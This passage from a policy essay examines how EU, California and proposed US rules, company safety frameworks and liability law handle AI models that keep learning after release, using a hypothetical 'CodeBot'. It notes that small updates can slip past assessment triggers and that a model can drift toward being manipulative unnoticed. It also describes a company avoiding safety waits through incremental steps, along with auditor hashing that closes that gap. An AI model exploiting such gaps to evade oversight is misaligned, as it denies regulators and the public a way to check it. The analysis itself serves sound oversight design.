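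Suppose CodeBot's developer started from another company's model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each five-hour update trains it on another five billion. If computation is proportional to the number of tokens, one update uses a three-thousandth of the original amount. After *n* updates, the total reaches a third when

*n* × (5 × 10⁹) / (15 × 10¹²) = 1/3, so *n* = 1,000

That takes about 208 days if the Commission adds the updates together. If it considers each one separately, CodeBot will never reach the threshold.

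Even the combined total of training computation is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Post-training changes a model greatly with a small fraction of the computation used to train it originally, and any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training comes to need less computation. A memory store requires no training, so it would never count towards the total.

When a company updates its own model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model. The company's duties continue throughout the model's life, so no one has to decide when an update creates a new version. A voluntary code of practice adds a deadline for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it must generally send the AI Office an updated safety report on their most capable models every six months (876 updates at CodeBot's pace), and sooner if the models' abilities change materially.

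### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving public bodies ways to check them. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

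California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must also publish a general safety framework and explain how they revisit and update it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so California largely leaves that decision to the developer.

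This is less lax than it sounds, because outsiders can spot a bad definition once it is published. If a company counted only changes too large for any five-hour update to make, it would have to say so publicly. But if the definition is vague, outsiders can't tell when a report is overdue.

The law also requires rolling summaries of companies' internal assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These could reveal a gradual change that never triggered a transparency report, but only if the change affected catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An update that made CodeBot more useful to hackers might qualify, but one that made Tom lonelier would not.

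SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Continual learning could therefore eventually push a model past that threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it, as Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Changing the definition would take a new law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft let the attorney general revise it, but that the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

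### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Some developers have published more precise triggers than any of these laws contain. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

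Anthropic's comparison with the last assessed model makes small improvements add up. If each CodeBot update raised effective compute by 0.1 percent, the total would reach a fourfold increase when

1.001ⁿ = 4, so *n* = ln 4 / ln 1.001 ≈ 1,387

At one update every five hours, reaching the fourfold threshold takes 289 days. The six-month rule would require an assessment well before then. If Anthropic had compared each version only with its predecessor, the fourfold rule would never have applied.

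| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Do small updates add up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan | Yes, if the plan sets fixed limits |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Only if somebody compares the system with the assessed version |
| EU rule for modified models | More than a third of the original computation | Only if the Commission adds the updates together |
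| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | It depends on the developer's own definition |
| Anthropic's 2024 framework | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | Yes |

But both companies' triggers were designed to detect growing abilities. CodeBot could refuse fewer requests each month without becoming more capable, and a measure of effective compute would not detect the change. Companies can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since done.

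### Who pays when a user has changed the model

Assessments will miss some faults, and then courts may have to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning from use makes that decision harder because it separates control of a model from expertise about it. AI labs now have most of both, which makes them a natural target for regulation. If customers can permanently change a model by using it, some control moves to people who know far less about how it works.

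In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent who uses it for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but may have no way to detect it. The developer has the expertise but released a model that behaved properly. The software company chose to put a learning system into an industry with known risks of discrimination, so a court might consider that company's liability instead.

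Continual learning also weakens rules that focus on companies' practices instead of particular models. A lab's careful development procedures offer less protection if the important changes happen later, at another organization.

One reply is that the agent has less control than the example suggests. A developer that hosts the model still decides what the system can learn, which rewards it receives and which updates are deployed, while the agent only supplies conversations. Wilf-Townsend allows for this by suggesting that regulators might look at how developers let their models change. The argument for holding the developer responsible is much weaker if the customer runs the model on its own computers and controls the training.

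Another reply is to divide responsibility by fault, as courts already do in many accident cases. Anthropic's Amodei favours this in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies would pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and following AI regulations would not alone protect them. To apply this to the insurance case, a court would need to know when the discrimination began and which conversations caused it. Barez warns that harm could come from the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. Without a log of updates, the clients might be unable to prove that anyone was at fault.

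Europe's new product liability directive removes the need to prove fault for some kinds of harm. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software updates under the manufacturer's control. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the insurance clients.

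If developers had to pay all damages, some would stop offering personal learning, or offer it only to customers who accept close monitoring. Wilf-Townsend points out that continuously monitoring individual copies would raise privacy concerns. If users had to pay instead, many could not afford the damages and some would be hard to find.

### Would the American bills reach updates?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

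Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This kind of licence controls continual learning only if the law treats a significant update as a new release. Otherwise, a company could get approval for CodeBot in January and be selling something quite different by June.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. A summary of the original July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), included "ongoing assessments". Repeated assessments would suit a learning system better than a single approval if they covered changes made since the previous assessment.

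The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit suits continual learning because it counts many small improvements as well as single large ones, so nobody has to define a new version. But like Anthropic's old trigger, it would not detect a system that became more manipulative or less willing to refuse while its capabilities stayed level.

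The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might help people like the insurance clients, who never agreed to use the model. But a court would have to decide whether a biased recommendation counts as such an action.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. CodeBot would go through 2,628 updates in those 18 months.

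### A delay set on purpose

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

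Slow retraining used to accidentally delay every kind of learning. Amodei's rule would delay only the loop in which AI models help build their successors, so a chatbot could keep learning from Tom every five hours throughout the 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Häggström, who wants development to stop, calls this inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland, who also favours a pause, thinks even a short wait is useful practice.

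Forecasts suggest that a waiting period would slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already allowed, which would be only slightly weaker. Lifland, using the same group's modelling, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

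A company could avoid a required wait for safety testing by improving its model in many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this gap by comparing each saved version of a model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, partly because problems involving memory and long tasks take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

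This design is also meant for models used inside a company, but a regulator could apply the same rule to products that learn from the public. With a ten-day wait on every update, CodeBot's users would always be 48 updates behind its newest weights. That would make live reinforcement learning less effective, so the developer would have good reason to update less often.
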